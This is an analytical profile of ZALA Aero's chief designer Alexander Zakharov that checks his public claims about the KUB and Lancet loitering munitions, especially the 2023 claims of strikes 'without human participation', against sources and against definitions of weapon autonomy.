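# Alexander Zakharov, founder and chief designer of the Russian drone maker ZALA Aero, and his public statements

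## Who Alexander Zakharov is and what ZALA Aero makes

Alexander Zakharov is a Russian drone designer and businessman. In 2003 he founded the drone maker ZALA Aero in Izhevsk, an arms-making city west of the Urals, and he is the chief designer of its two best-known weapons, the KUB and the Lancet. Both are loitering munitions, which are small one-way drones that carry a warhead and can wait over an area before diving on a target. Russia has used them in Ukraine since 2022. Zakharov gives interviews, talks to reporters at arms shows and shows ministers around his factories. Some of his remarks, especially those in a July 2023 television interview about strikes "without human participation", bear on a long-running argument over how far weapons already in use pick their own targets.

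Little is on record about his life before the company. According to ZALA's *About the Company*, he started in an ordinary model-aircraft club and won championships. The company mentions no degree or earlier job, and it is unclear whether he ever trained formally as an engineer. Romanovskiy (2023), in *Who, How and Where Buys Components for the Deadliest Suicide Drones*, an investigation for the independent Russian outlet IStories, quoted him as someone "who was born and works in the city of gunsmiths", meaning Izhevsk.

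His titles vary with the source and the year. Novichkov's *Army 2021*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, called him director general, the person who runs the company, as had reports from 2015. Most recent sources call him chief designer, and some Russian ones use the grander "general designer". In January 2026 ZALA's website still listed him as "CEO and chief designer", but by June it listed him only as chief designer. He may have handed over the daily running of the firm, or someone may just have rewritten the page.

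Romanovskiy found that in mid-2023 Zakharov held 50.85% of CST and the arms maker Kalashnikov held the rest. CST, a limited company registered in 2010, is the main legal entity behind the ZALA brand. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, calls Zakharov "owner and chief designer" and has served him in absentia with a notice of suspicion for aiding a war of aggression. For readers of his statements, his being both owner and designer matters more than his exact title, because he is one of the few people who certainly know what the Lancet's software does and he also earns money when buyers think highly of it.

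### From pipelines to warheads

Luzin (2023), in *Russian Military Drones*, a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute in the United States, gives the best outside account of the company's early years. Luzin dates the founding to 2004, a year later than ZALA does. The first production drone went to the Interior Ministry, which oversees the police, in 2006. In 2010, police near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia planned to use a ZALA drone to monitor their district, search for people and detect forest fires.

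Gazprom, the state gas company, then hired ZALA to monitor more than 2,000 km of its pipelines, and other large oil and gas firms bought drones to inspect pipes and power lines. ZALA tested its aircraft aboard an icebreaker in 2008 and agreed a sale to Turkmenistan's interior ministry in 2009. Russia's emergencies ministry has flown ZALA drones for more than 15 years, according to ZALA's *The Head of the Russian EMERCOM got acquainted with the production*. The civil business has continued, and in 2026 ZALA claimed to survey over five million kilometres of pipelines and related infrastructure a year in more than 30,000 flights. That is roughly 170 km a flight, a believable distance for a small winged drone following a pipe.

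The army was a late customer. Luzin thinks the Defence Ministry probably considered ZALA's drones unreliable in combat, because they ran on imported commercial electronics that were hard to fit into the army's command and communication systems. Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008 convinced the generals that they needed drones urgently, but they first turned to licensed Israeli designs and to the Orlan-10, a reconnaissance drone from another Russian firm. By Luzin's account, ZALA got contracts with the ministry only in 2016. The company showed the KUB and the Lancet in 2019.

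The military may have made little use of ZALA drones until around 2022, despite contracts from 2016. In TASS's *Russian army begins to actively use ZALA drones* (2022), Kalashnikov's president, Alan Lushnikov, said that "any ZALA UAVs are new for the Russian Defense Ministry", which is hard to reconcile with those contracts unless he meant use on any real scale. Sales figures support that reading. Romanovskiy, writing in June 2023, counted 3.3 billion roubles (about $39 million) in state contracts since 2011 with clients such as the interior and emergencies ministries and state companies. Documents obtained by IStories put sales to the military at 5.3 billion roubles in 2022 and 2023 alone. ZALA thus went from supplying police and pipeline drones to being mainly an arms maker in about eighteen months, during the same period in which Zakharov made his most striking claims.

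### How a Lancet strike works

A loitering munition circles for a while looking for a target, as a reconnaissance drone does. Instead of returning, it destroys itself on the target, which is why newspapers call it a kamikaze drone. A cruise missile, by contrast, typically flies to a target chosen before launch.

The KUB is the simpler of ZALA's two attack drones. It carries a 3 kg payload, flies at up to 130 km/h and stays up for half an hour. The Lancet weighs up to 12 kg at take-off and reaches targets 40 km away, according to Air Recognition's *Russia actively engages ZALA Aero drones* (2022), reprinted from the state news agency TASS. It can fly to a set of coordinates, steer by its camera, or combine the two. A television link sends the camera's picture back to the operator.

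The Lancet's small camera and limited battery make it hard to search for a truck forty kilometres away. Russian crews therefore first send out a ZALA reconnaissance drone, such as the Z-16 or the Z-20, to look for a target. Its crew passes the coordinates to a second crew, which launches a Lancet towards that point. As the Lancet gets close, its operator finds the target on the screen and puts the drone into its dive. The reconnaissance drone stays overhead and films the result.

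In August 2026 a senior drone operator with the call sign Ketl told the Russian state broadcaster's Vesti news service that the ZALA drone also stays above the target during the attack and relays the Lancet's radio link, so that the crew can guide the Lancet almost to the ground (Миронов, 2026, *В ВС РФ рассказали о связке дронов ZALA и "Ланцет"*). The relay helps because a drone that dives behind a hill or a row of trees loses its direct line to a distant antenna, while an aircraft high above still has a direct line to both the drone and the antenna.

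Ukraine's SSU describes much the same division of labour as the soldier on state media, in which ZALA drones search for targets, adjust fire and record the hits, and Lancets strike. The soldier's account alone would be thin evidence, but it is reasonable to believe it when both sides agree. In the routine they describe, people search for and choose the targets, and the Lancet does rather little loitering.

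Russian pro-war channels on the messaging service Telegram regularly publish reports of Lancet strikes, as Romanovskiy noted. Filming strikes from a second drone overhead affects what the public knows, because it gives these channels potential material and they have no reason to publish the misses.

### Who chooses the target

People often talk about drones without clearly distinguishing "automatic", "autonomous" and "intelligent", and Zakharov does the same. His statements are easier to judge if we ask who or what picks the target and how late a person can still change the outcome.

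Operator guidance is the lowest level of autonomy. A person watches the drone's video, chooses the target and can correct the flight until impact. Both armies in Ukraine fly thousands of cheap racing drones fitted with explosives, and the pilots usually steer them by video all the way to the target.

With target lock, a person still chooses the target, but the weapon then follows it without help. For example, a soldier with a Javelin, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, puts the sight on a tank, locks on, fires and takes cover. Armies call this "fire and forget". Target lock is useful on a drone because it helps protect against electronic warfare, the jamming or deceiving of radio links and satellite navigation. If the link breaks in the last seconds of the dive, a drone with a lock can carry on.

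An autonomous weapon goes further, selecting and attacking targets without human action once somebody has activated it. This is the US Defense Department's standard, and Gregory Allen explained its use in *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, a 2022 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The key words in the American policy are "select and engage targets", and Israel's Harpy does both. It can circle over a battlefield for hours, searching for enemy radar emissions, and dives on a radar it detects. Its crew decides where and when to send it, but no person picks out that particular radar.

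The Harpy dates from the late 1980s, so modern artificial intelligence cannot be what makes a weapon autonomous. Allen pointed out that heat-seeking missiles such as the Javelin and the Stinger use image-processing algorithms that were once state of the art, yet they do not count as autonomous weapons because a soldier has already chosen the target. A weapon's level of autonomy depends more on whether it is allowed to attack without a person choosing the target than on how sophisticated its technology is.

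This makes target recognition hard to classify. The term covers software that finds objects in a camera image and sorts them into classes such as tank or radar. Allen cited a report by the Russian news agency RIA Novosti about a planned digital catalogue of NATO equipment, which Russian drones would use to identify vehicles and mark them on a map for a command post. An officer reading the map would still decide what to attack. If engineers connected the same software directly to the dive command, the drone would be an autonomous weapon. So a claim that a drone can recognise a tank is not enough to establish that it is an autonomous weapon.

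A recent company claim shows how easily the levels of autonomy can be confused. At a naval show in June 2026, ZALA told TASS that a Lancet whose communication links have broken can finish its attack "without human participation". Vesti used nearly the same words in its headline for an item by Балакирев, in *Zala*. Finishing an attack presupposes that somebody began one, and if an operator had already marked the target, this is target lock, which the Javelin also uses. The company also spoke of an "autonomous mode" under jamming, which might be the same capability or something more. These statements came from the company, not from Zakharov himself.

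In November 2026 ZALA announced "Arsenal", an onboard artificial intelligence platform that it says can guide drones to targets without satellite navigation, according to Lenta.ru's *Дроны ZALA ударят по цели без спутниковой навигации* (2026). A drone that can navigate despite jamming is a better weapon, but that ability does not show who chose its target.

### Where his statements come from

Most of what the public has heard from Zakharov comes through sympathetic media. On Russian state television in April 2021, when few people had heard of the Lancet, the presenter Dmitry Kiselyov introduced a report on it by boasting that it left Turkey's Bayraktar drones "no chance" and "also mines the sky", as Romanovskiy recorded. After the political commentator Sergei Mikheev praised ZALA on the state radio station Vesti FM, the company published his praise on its website under the title *One Step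 Ahead*. When the magazine TechInsider interviewed Zakharov about a radio network for drones, ZALA published a summary with its own selection of his words.

The foreign trade press has also quoted Zakharov. Novichkov spoke to him at the Army 2021 show near Moscow, and his comments on the progress of the KUB's state trials were specific enough to check against later events. But the conversation was short and took place at an exhibition where ZALA was displaying a new mock-up. Reporters at such events get news about products and seldom ask follow-up questions.

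Translation also introduces errors. ZALA's English website refers to the company's "ballistic missiles" with a range of over 100 km and lists "data cryptocurrencies" among its drones' safety features. ZALA makes no ballistic missiles. Presumably a translation program mistranslated a Russian abbreviation for unmanned aircraft and the word for encryption. These errors are harmless, but the difference between "automatic" and "autonomous" is much easier to lose in translation, and readers would not notice.

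Reporters in Izhevsk may also have reason not to press ZALA on how its weapons work. In early February 2024 the editors of Izhevsky Venik, a news channel on Telegram, said that three unknown men had abducted their journalist Alexander Skvortsov, beaten him and warned him to stop writing about ZALA. The channel had just run a series on Lancet production. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Izhevsk journalist abducted and beaten for reporting on local defence contractor* (2024) reported the editors' account, including their suspicion that Zakharov was personally involved and their complaint that the police had refused to investigate. The allegation against Zakharov is unproven.

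Sources like these are good evidence of what Zakharov said, on what occasion and under which title. They also show what ZALA wants customers and officials to believe. They are poor evidence that a weapon performs as he describes. Checking that requires accounts from people with other interests, or documents not written for publicity, such as the sales records behind Romanovskiy's investigation. Ukrainian agencies know the drones first-hand, but they are at war with the people who build them and have their own reasons to stress the danger.

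Zakharov's best-known production figure is a fifty-fold rise in output of high-precision weapons since the full-scale war began. He gave it to Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, during a visit to a ZALA group plant, according to Defense Mirror's *ZALA Group Announces Fifty Fold Surge in High Precision Weapons Production*. The company did not specify which weapons the figure covered or give a starting number, and a rise from ten weapons to five hundred would also be fifty-fold. Luzin, writing in November 2023, still called Russia's use of its own loitering munitions "insignificant", and the SSU has put ZALA's wartime production at almost 5,000 drones of all kinds. All three statements could be true, but without a starting number nobody outside the company can work out how many Lancets the increase represents.

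## What he said when the KUB and Lancet were new, 2019 to 2021

ZALA showed its first loitering munition, the KUB, at the IDEX arms fair in Abu Dhabi in February 2019. The KUB is a small flying wing, about 1.2 metres across, launched from a catapult. In June Kalashnikov followed it with the Lancet, in time for the Army-2019 show near Moscow. The Lancet looks more like a missile, with two sets of X-shaped fins and a rear propeller, and it came in two sizes. Army Recognition (2019), a defence news site, reported from the show that the Lancet-3 weighed 12 kg, carried 3 kg and flew for 40 minutes, while the Lancet-1 weighed 5 kg, carried 1 kg and flew for 30. Both cruised at 80 to 110 km/h.

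The Lancet's more important difference from the KUB was its video link. Vladimir Dmitriyev, then Kalashnikov's director general, said at the launch that an operator could control the Lancet even in the last stage of its flight. The KUB had no such link, according to *ZALA Lancet drone*, a ZALA Aero feature from that summer.

### July 2019: the Lancet's factory trials

In July Zakharov told TASS that the Lancet had fully completed its factory trials, which are the maker's own tests and normally come before the military's state trials. The Lancet was still at an early stage of the official process. Kalashnikov did not announce until August 2021 that the Defence Ministry had agreed the drone's technical requirements, according to Air Recognition's *Russian Defense Ministry agrees requirements to Lancet combat drone*. Russian special forces had already used it in Syria by then. Zakharov's statement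 was modest, and there is no particular reason to doubt it.

He also told TASS that ZALA turns each of its drones into a completely new vehicle about every three years: "Only the exterior and the name remain from the predecessor." ZALA had been showing attack drones for only five months, so he was presumably thinking mostly of its reconnaissance aircraft. But if ZALA redesigned the Lancet as often, a Lancet from 2019 is poor evidence about the software in one from 2023.

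The same news item makes a much bolder claim, describing the Lancet as a weapon "capable of independently detecting the assigned target and destroying it". In the English version that Air Recognition (2019) carried, Zakharov's quoted words begin only after this sentence, when he talks about the television channel. A month earlier, Kalashnikov had used almost the same wording in its sales text, which UAS Vision reprinted in *New Loitering Munition from ZALA Aero* (2019). That text calls the Lancet "a smart multipurpose weapon, capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target". Most likely, a TASS writer padded out a short interview with the company's product description, as news agencies often do.

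By April 2022, Army Recognition's *Russia armed forces have tested in Syria serial production of kamikaze drones* (2022), which also drew on TASS, had attributed the sentence to Zakharov, reporting that he "said" the Lancet could independently find the assigned target. This does not appear to come from a new interview. The quotation that follows is the 2019 remark about the television channel in a slightly different translation, and after it comes the remark about redesigns every three years, now reduced to an upgrade of the electronics.

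The sentence is weak evidence of anything Zakharov said, though he may well have agreed with it and, as chief designer, may even have helped to write it. The wording also varies on the most important point, which is whether the drone chooses its own target. A drone that finds an "assigned" target could be doing little more than target lock, because somebody has already chosen the target, while one that finds "a target" might be choosing for itself.

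In the company feature, Zakharov spoke about the Lancet in more practical terms. "The double X is our absolute know-how," he explained, adding that the layout handles better in a dive and makes the drone smaller. An ordinary aeroplane has to bank before it can turn sharply, whereas wings in an X can push the drone sideways as readily as up or down, which helps against a moving vehicle. The feature's other claims, including "independent reconnaissance" and the near impossibility of intercepting a Lancet, are ZALA's, not his.

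### April 2021: Syria and the minefield in the sky

Zakharov's next big appearance was in a report that Dmitry Kiselyov introduced on the state channel Rossiya-1 in April 2021. Much of it concerned Syria, where Russian special forces had been testing ZALA's munitions. Rossiya-1 showed a Lancet attacking a pickup truck in Idlib province that supposedly carried commanders of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist rebel group, and said the target was destroyed. Sébastien Roblin, who writes on military history, was less sure in *Drones Hunting Drones* (The National Interest, 2021), because footage from a second drone overhead shows the Lancet hitting the ground in front of the truck, which looked to him like a near miss. Rossiya-1 also dated a KUB strike to October 2015, more than three years before ZALA first showed the KUB. Army Recognition called that claim dubious in its report on the broadcast.

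Zakharov used the programme to promote an idea he called "air mining". Lancets would circle over an area until an enemy drone arrived, then dive and ram it. He described this as the first system of its kind in the world and said the Lancet "can fly to the sky and mine the air for several hours."

No single Lancet could do that. A Lancet-3 can fly for 40 minutes, so keeping one over a given point for four hours would take at least six in turn, if each spent its whole flight there. If the point is 20 km from the catapult, each Lancet takes about 11 minutes to get there at full cruising speed, and the number rises to nine. ZALA went further than its founder and spoke of "tens of hours", as Mark Episkopos noted in The National Interest's *The Flying Kalashnikov* (2021). Covering one point for twenty hours would take at least thirty Lancets.

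Episkopos assumed that squadrons of Lancets would rotate and recharge between flights. But the Lancet-3 isn't designed to be recovered, as Roblin pointed out, so most of those thirty would be lost whether or not an enemy came. The Russian military journalist Vladimir Shcherbakov says in the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian UAV Technology and Loitering Munitions* that crews of loitering munitions must send an unused one to another target or to a safe area to destroy itself, although some modern types can reportedly return. The comparison with a minefield fails here because mines can stay in the ground for months at no further cost.

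Zakharov's argument about speed has a similar gap. He put enemy combat drones at about 150 km/h and said that "with our 300 km/h dive" the Lancet would hit them "quite calmly". Both figures may be right, but the Lancet reaches 300 km/h only in a dive. Its top speed in level flight is 110 km/h, too slow to keep up with a drone flying at 150 km/h. So the Lancet has to start above its target and close to its path. A vertical dive from one kilometre above takes 12 seconds at 300 km/h, during which the target travels 500 metres.

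Someone or something therefore has to predict where the target will be. Roblin thought this would probably require a seeker on the Lancet or guidance from a ground sensor, and perhaps more speed and altitude. ZALA's demonstration video showed a Lancet ramming a Turkish Bayraktar. That drone can fly at 5,500 to 8,200 metres, quite possibly higher than the Lancet can climb, which would prevent the Lancet from diving on it. According to Army Recognition, ZALA was testing the system on balloons, which do not take evasive action or fly at 150 km/h.

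Roblin nevertheless thought that ZALA's designers had "their heads in the right place". Cheap drones were spreading, and an army that shoots them down with expensive missiles will run out of money or missiles first, so it makes sense to hunt them with something equally cheap. He suggested a version with longer endurance, or one tethered to a generator on the ground until a target appeared. Kalashnikov has since moved in that direction. By June 2026 it was planning layered defences that included high-speed interceptor drones with a range of 7 to 10 km, a spokesperson told TASS (2026). These drones are purpose-built interceptors, however, and there seems to be no public record of Lancets mining the air in combat. Zakharov proposed the idea early but was probably wrong to think the Lancet was the right aircraft for it.

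A claim of "100 percent effectiveness" in launches from a boat also comes from this broadcast. Army Recognition gave the figure without quotation marks, next to a remark by Zakharov about launching the Lancet from a boat at full speed, so it may be his or the programme's. It is based on "several" launches. If there were five, a weapon that works 75 percent of the time would have about a one in four chance of completing them all without a failure. It is also unclear whether "effectiveness" meant hitting a target or just getting into the air.

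### The comparison with Israel

Zakharov also told Rossiya-1 that Russia had not lagged behind Israel, widely regarded as the world's leading drone producer. He added that "there is already a tendency for Israel to copy some things from us". ZALA had made a narrower claim in its 2019 feature, saying that Israeli munitions were usually built like ordinary aeroplanes and so manoeuvred worse than the X-shaped Lancet.

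Army Recognition rejected the boast in an article also copyrighted to TASS. Israel Aerospace Industries created the Harop, a large loitering munition, in the first half of the 2000s, well over a decade before the KUB. Azerbaijan used the Harop and the smaller Israeli Orbiter 1K against Armenian forces in autumn 2020, while Russia was still testing. As for copying, the Hero-120 from the Israeli firm UVision resembles the Lancet and belongs to a family that long predates it. That also weakens ZALA's claim to have been first with the double X.

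The size of the gap depends on the comparison. The Harop carries a warhead of about 23 kg and has a range of about 1,000 km, against 3 kg and 40 km for the Lancet-3, but it costs many times more and does a different job. Zakharov could have made a respectable case that the Lancet was competitive among small, cheap munitions. But he claimed general parity when workers were still assembling Lancets by hand, and the objections to that claim are hard to answer. Hambling (2021) likewise judged in *Russia Plans 'Flying Minefield' To Counter Drone Attacks* that Russia had "lagged conspicuously" behind Israel, the United States and China in unmanned aviation.

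### August 2021: the KUB's state trials and a naval version

Zakharov was more careful with the trade press. At the Army 2021 show on 24 August, he told Novichkov that the main stage of the KUB's state testing was over. The military had proposed changes during the trials, including a version for ships that would protect territorial waters. He said ZALA had begun work on one for "high-speed boats and special-purpose ships" and would test it at sea with the customer after the state tests of the basic KUB ended. ZALA planned to launch it first from boats like Kalashnikov's BK-016, and later to build a container launcher that could send up swarms from a ship's deck.

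The first part of this held up well. The KUB passed its acceptance trials in November 2021, three months after the conversation, and TASS reported tests of a seaborne KUB the same month, which matches the sequence Zakharov had given. Public reports of the naval version stop there, and neither a navy order nor a deck launcher for swarms seems to be on public record. The ordinary KUB also arrived later than the trials suggested. Army Recognition reported that batch deliveries to the army would begin in 2022, but by September of that year Air Recognition was giving 2023. Russia used some KUBs in Ukraine before then, presumably from early or trial batches.

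### How the KUB came to be called an AI weapon

In March 2022, in the third week of the full-scale invasion, photographs of damaged KUBs spread on Telegram and Twitter. WIRED's *Russia's Killer Drone in Ukraine Raises Fears About AI in Warfare* (2022) described the KUB as a drone that "boasts the ability to identify targets using artificial intelligence". Zakharov had made no such claim to TASS, Rossiya-1 or Novichkov. WIRED relied on ZALA's promotional material, quoting the phrase "intelligent detection and recognition of objects by class and type in real time".

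ZALA had written that phrase about a different product, AIVI (Artificial Intelligence Visual Identification), which it announced in August 2019 at the MAKS air show near Moscow. AIVI combines cameras that cover all the ground below a drone with onboard software that finds and classifies objects, more than 1,000 at a time by ZALA's count. The drone therefore sends down less video, and the operator has less to watch. ZALA Aero's release, *New Technology Based on Artificial Intelligence AIVI* (2019), lists uses such as aerial reconnaissance, searches for missing people, and the detection of fires, illegal dumps and oil spills, but does not mention the KUB.

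WIRED said it was unclear whether the KUB had operated this way in Ukraine, and quoted people who doubted it. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said makers of loitering munitions "talk up their autonomous features" when the autonomy often consists of steering towards a target an operator has identified. Samuel Bendett, who studies the Russian military at the think tank CNA, asked how a drone could make sense of a battlefield that confused Russia's own ground forces.

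Other outlets were less cautious. Fortune's *A.I. drones used in the Ukraine war raise fears of killer robots* (Kahn, 2022) said that the KUB's operator could upload a picture of a target before launch and the drone would find similar targets by itself, though it also said that the operator chooses when to attack. Later that year, Army Recognition's *Russian forces in Ukraine use drone with Artificial Intelligence technology* completely conflated the two products, citing the 2019 AIVI announcement as evidence that Russian drones were picking out Western military equipment in Ukraine.

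Gregory Allen examined this question in a 2022 commentary for CSIS. He wrote that the AIVI release never mentioned the KUB or military uses, though "aerial reconnaissance" could cover both. He also doubted that ZALA could easily have adapted the software from civilian to military use. Developers train image-recognition software on labelled examples that closely resemble what it will be used to identify, and a company can collect those from an oil firm far more easily than from an enemy army. Kalashnikov had also talked openly about its hopes for AI weapons, so it was unlikely to have kept quiet if the KUB were one.

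In its original announcement of the KUB, Kalashnikov said that an operator enters the target's coordinates by hand or the system takes them from a "payload targeting image". Allen thought the second method sounded like ordinary target lock. An executive at Rostec, the state arms group that part-owns Kalashnikov, had called the KUB a domestic analogue of the Orbiter 1K, whose crew select the target on a live video feed before the drone attacks.

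The comparison with the Orbiter is the weakest part of Allen's case. If the early KUB had no video link for guidance, as ZALA itself implied in 2019, its crew could hardly have worked the way an Orbiter crew does. Perhaps the image came from another drone, or somebody loaded it before launch, as Kahn believed. If it showed one particular building, a person would still have chosen the target, but if it represented a type of vehicle and the drone was free to dive on the first match, the KUB would be an autonomous weapon. Kalashnikov mentioned only coordinates in its announcement, though, and a drone that flies to given coordinates is closer to a small, slow cruise missile. Even without the Orbiter comparison, the evidence better supports Allen's conclusion that a person probably chooses the KUB's target.

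Allen was more cautious about the Lancet. He quoted Kalashnikov's sales text about "autonomously finding and hitting a target" as a sign that the company was marketing the Lancet as an autonomous weapon that crews could also fly by remote control. The same Rostec executive had likened the Lancet to the Harop. Allen wrote that Russia had used the Lancet under remote control in Syria and that observers had not yet confirmed its presence in Ukraine. He expected that once it arrived, jamming would tempt Russia to switch on the autonomous function, if the Lancet performed as advertised. His evidence for that function was the sales text of June 2019, and Zakharov added little to it publicly until his television interview of July 2023.

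## The July 2023 interview: automatic strikes and "no intelligence"

On 16 July 2023 Rossiya-1 broadcast a twelve-minute report on the Lancet, in which the reporter Alexander Rogatkin interviewed Zakharov and toured his factory. Zakharov's best-known remarks on autonomy come from this programme. The fullest English version is the transcript *Russian TV Report About 'Lancet' Kamikaze Drones* (2023) by MEMRI, an American organisation that translates foreign broadcasts. It labels the speakers, which is useful because Rogatkin made several of the boldest claims himself.

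Zakharov said the Lancet came in two models, Item 51 and Item 52, with different ranges and warheads. Rogatkin then unveiled Item 53, a new generation with folding wings that flies out of its own transport container or a launcher holding several drones. Zakharov said little about it beyond praising its ease of use and "complete invulnerability to countermeasures". The Russian news site www1.ru translated the remark a little more modestly, as "practical independence from any means of counteraction", in *New generation of Russian Lancet drones will be virtually invulnerable, developers say*. When Rogatkin asked whether Item 53 would have a secure radio channel or no channel at all, Zakharov would not go into detail.

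Rogatkin then described a swarm. A "neural network" would join the drones into a single unit, any drone that found a group of targets would alert the others, and each would pick a target. He said ZALA had already worked out this technology on the previous generation of Lancets. Zakharov replied that the company had conducted "a series of combat experiments" at the level of "fully automatic application, without human participation". He did not mention a swarm or a neural network.

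The Kyiv Independent's *How Russia's homegrown Lancet drone became so feared in Ukraine* (2023) quoted him as saying "fully autonomous" where MEMRI has "fully automatic", and added in brackets that the tests were of Item 53. That addition is doubtful because Rogatkin had just been talking about older Lancets, and Zakharov more likely meant experiments with those. Zakharov did not say when or where the tests took place, how many flights there were, or how many succeeded.

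Rogatkin then asked whether the drone had taken off and found its target by itself. Zakharov said a person gives the command and sets the area of attack, and can also restrict the drone to armoured vehicles, in which case it does not attack pickups or soldiers. He said it prioritises expensive equipment: "if it sees both a tank and a radar, it will target the radar." So "without human participation" was an exaggeration, since a person still decides when, where and against what types of target to send the drone. But in this mode, no person looks at a particular vehicle and decides to destroy it.

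### A pickup, a tank and a radar

Suppose an operator sends a Lancet to a few square kilometres of farmland and permits it to attack armour, artillery and air defence equipment. There is a pickup on the road, a tank under some trees and a truck-mounted radar in a field. The drone's software identifies all three in the camera image and rules out the pickup because it is not a permitted type. It then compares the prices of the tank and the radar and finds that the radar costs more, so the drone dives on the radar, which the operator may never have known was there.

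The example works only if the operator has permitted air defence equipment as a target. Zakharov's "only armour" setting would exclude a radar on an ordinary truck, as it does the pickup, and the Lancet would hit the tank. He moved from one setting to the other without saying so. The translations also disagree about who has the price list. In MEMRI's version the operator has it, while in www1.ru's the drone apparently does. The Russian pronoun *on* can mean "he" or "it", which may explain the difference. In both versions the drone picks the radar over the tank.

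A weapon that works this way is autonomous by the American standard, because no person picked out the radar. Zakharov could object that the operator has already chosen the target by choosing a place and a type. The objection has some merit, especially if the area is small and scouts have just checked that it holds only enemy armour. But a Harpy's crew also chooses the place and knows that the weapon attacks only radars, and the Harpy still meets the standard. Zakharov's Lancet would automate more of the choice than a Harpy does, since it would have to tell several types of target apart and rank them.

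Ranking targets by price also makes some recognition errors worse. Zakharov gave no error rate, but as an illustration, suppose the software mistakes a pickup for a radar one time in fifty and there are twenty pickups in the area. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about one in three, and the drone would then rank that pickup above a real tank. The ban on pickups would not prevent this, because the software would have labelled the pickup a radar. Zakharov also did not mention any step for telling a Russian tank from a Ukrainian one, though both armies use Soviet-designed tanks. In the procedure he described, Russian crews are protected only if the operator has drawn the area correctly.

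Zakharov described the restriction to armour as optional for the operator, and Lancet crews also attack lighter vehicles. In May 2026, *"Lancet" with AI destroyed Western equipment, including the Swedish-British BvS 10 "Viking"*, a www1.ru article based on ZALA material, listed three pickups carrying personnel, a minivan and two trucks among one detachment's targets.

Rogatkin's swarm would need a way to divide up targets, which Zakharov's rule lacks. Without one, ten Lancets with the same price list would all dive on the same radar. Drones would normally do this by radio, which an enemy can jam. Without a radio link, the operator could assign each drone its own patch of ground in advance, but the drones could not share what they found. So it matters that Zakharov would not say whether Item 53 had a channel. Rogatkin also seems to have confused neural networks, a type of trained software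 that can recognise images, with the communications networks that drones use to share information.

### Is it artificial intelligence?

According to Rogatkin, Zakharov laughed at Western experts who had concluded from Lancet debris that the drone was smarter than they had thought, because he "does not believe in artificial intelligence". Zakharov himself said "There is no intelligence there", arguing that any AI consists of "a certain set of algorithms and decision-making rules". Rogatkin also said Zakharov had a simpler name for the Lancet, "software-defined weaponry".

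Zakharov is right that AI consists of algorithms. But this is also true of chess programs and chatbots, so if it meant that the Lancet contains no AI, then no system would. He seems to have been objecting to the word "intelligence", which is a respectable opinion among engineers but has no bearing on whether the Lancet is an autonomous weapon.

The price list is a plain rule. A spreadsheet can sort equipment by cost, and an officer can check every line. Recognising the equipment is much harder. Nobody has written rules that reliably identify a tank from above when it is half under a net, in snow or at dusk. Developers usually train a model on labelled images instead, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The result is still an algorithm, but nobody can check it line by line, so engineers find out where it fails mostly by testing it.

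ZALA would have needed many images of military vehicles to train such a model, and Allen had doubted in 2022 that it could easily get them. This was probably less of an obstacle a year later. Rogatkin counted about 400 Lancet strikes on public video, and the reconnaissance drones must have filmed far more. Other Russians were working on the same problem. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of autonomous targeting by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, names a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology as a co-author of patents on automatically recognising military vehicles. ZALA could plausibly have run the experiments Zakharov described, though this is little evidence of how well they went.

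The company has since advertised AI enthusiastically. ZALA's undated promotional text *Intelligence reconnaissance* praises Lancet systems "with onboard artificial intelligence". In 2026, ZALA's *To the 70th anniversary of AI* marked the anniversary of the Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, by promoting neural networks that detect fires and oil spills. In May 2026, www1.ru described IRRA, the Lancet's guidance and recognition system, as a neural network algorithm that recognises types of target by their appearance and steers the drone to their weakest points.

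If that description is accurate, a Lancet with IRRA contains what most engineers would call AI. None of these advertisements quotes Zakharov, so he may still dislike the term while his company uses it to sell drones. Under the name IRRA, ZALA also sells oil and gas companies software that classifies objects in drone video and sends the results to a ground station. A mention of IRRA alone therefore does not show whether the software is informing an operator or steering a warhead.

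### Can the Lancet be jammed?

Rogatkin asked Zakharov a leading question: electronic warfare can't throw the Lancet off course, right? "Right," Zakharov answered, explaining that the "computational circuit" is on the drone itself. "It can be destroyed physically, but that's it," he said.

Having the computer on board protects some functions from jamming, including target lock. But a crew using operator guidance needs the drone's video to find the target, and jamming can cut that off. The Lancet could be immune only if it needed neither an operator nor satellite navigation after launch. Zakharov's claim about jamming therefore makes most sense for the automatic mode he had just described, and much less for the way crews normally use the drone.

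ZALA's later announcements suggest that radio links still matter. At the IDEX arms fair in February 2025, ZALA promoted the Lancet's "interference-protected communication channel", which would be of little use to a drone that needed no link. As worded in Lenta.ru's *Раскрыта способность «Ланцета» довести атаку до конца даже без участия человека* (2026), ZALA's June 2026 claim about broken links covered only attacks already begun, so it was narrower than Zakharov's 2023 claim.

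An enemy can also target the reconnaissance drone that guides the attack. In November 2023 the former Ukrainian president Petro Poroshenko began raising 150 million hryvnias (about $4.2 million) for a jamming station. According to the Kyiv Independent, he said it could blind Russian reconnaissance drones up to 20 km away and stop them from directing Lancets. The idea was sound whether or not the station worked as promised, because a crew has to find a target before it can send a Lancet.

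Zakharov also said he was not worried about the enemy capturing a Lancet, because its software was protected. Ukrainian authorities showed Nvidia and Xilinx chips from a downed Lancet in March 2023, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* traced key components to Western firms. But identifying the hardware does not reveal what the software does. If the protection works as Zakharov said, his claims about autonomy are harder to check from wreckage.

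### How Lancets find their targets in service

The first supposed evidence of an autonomous strike appeared on 21 October 2023, when Russian Telegram channels posted a video, purportedly from an Item 53, of a drone diving on a Czech-made Vampire rocket launcher. On the screen, a box surrounded the launcher beside the Russian words for "Target locked". The Kyiv Independent took this to imply that the drone had found and attacked the launcher autonomously, but an operator who had picked the launcher by hand could have seen the same thing. Two weeks later Andrii Yusov, a spokesman for Ukrainian military intelligence, said there was no evidence that Russia was using Item 53 on a large scale and that nobody could verify the Russian media's claims about it.

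The Lancet-E, the export version of the system, also lacked Item 53 when ZALA showed it at the Dubai Airshow in November 2025. *Dubai Airshow 2025* (Novichkov, 2025) lists a reconnaissance drone and four attack drones, all of them versions of Items 51 and 52. Russia might be keeping the newer Item 53 for itself, but Item 53 is at least not the standard Lancet.

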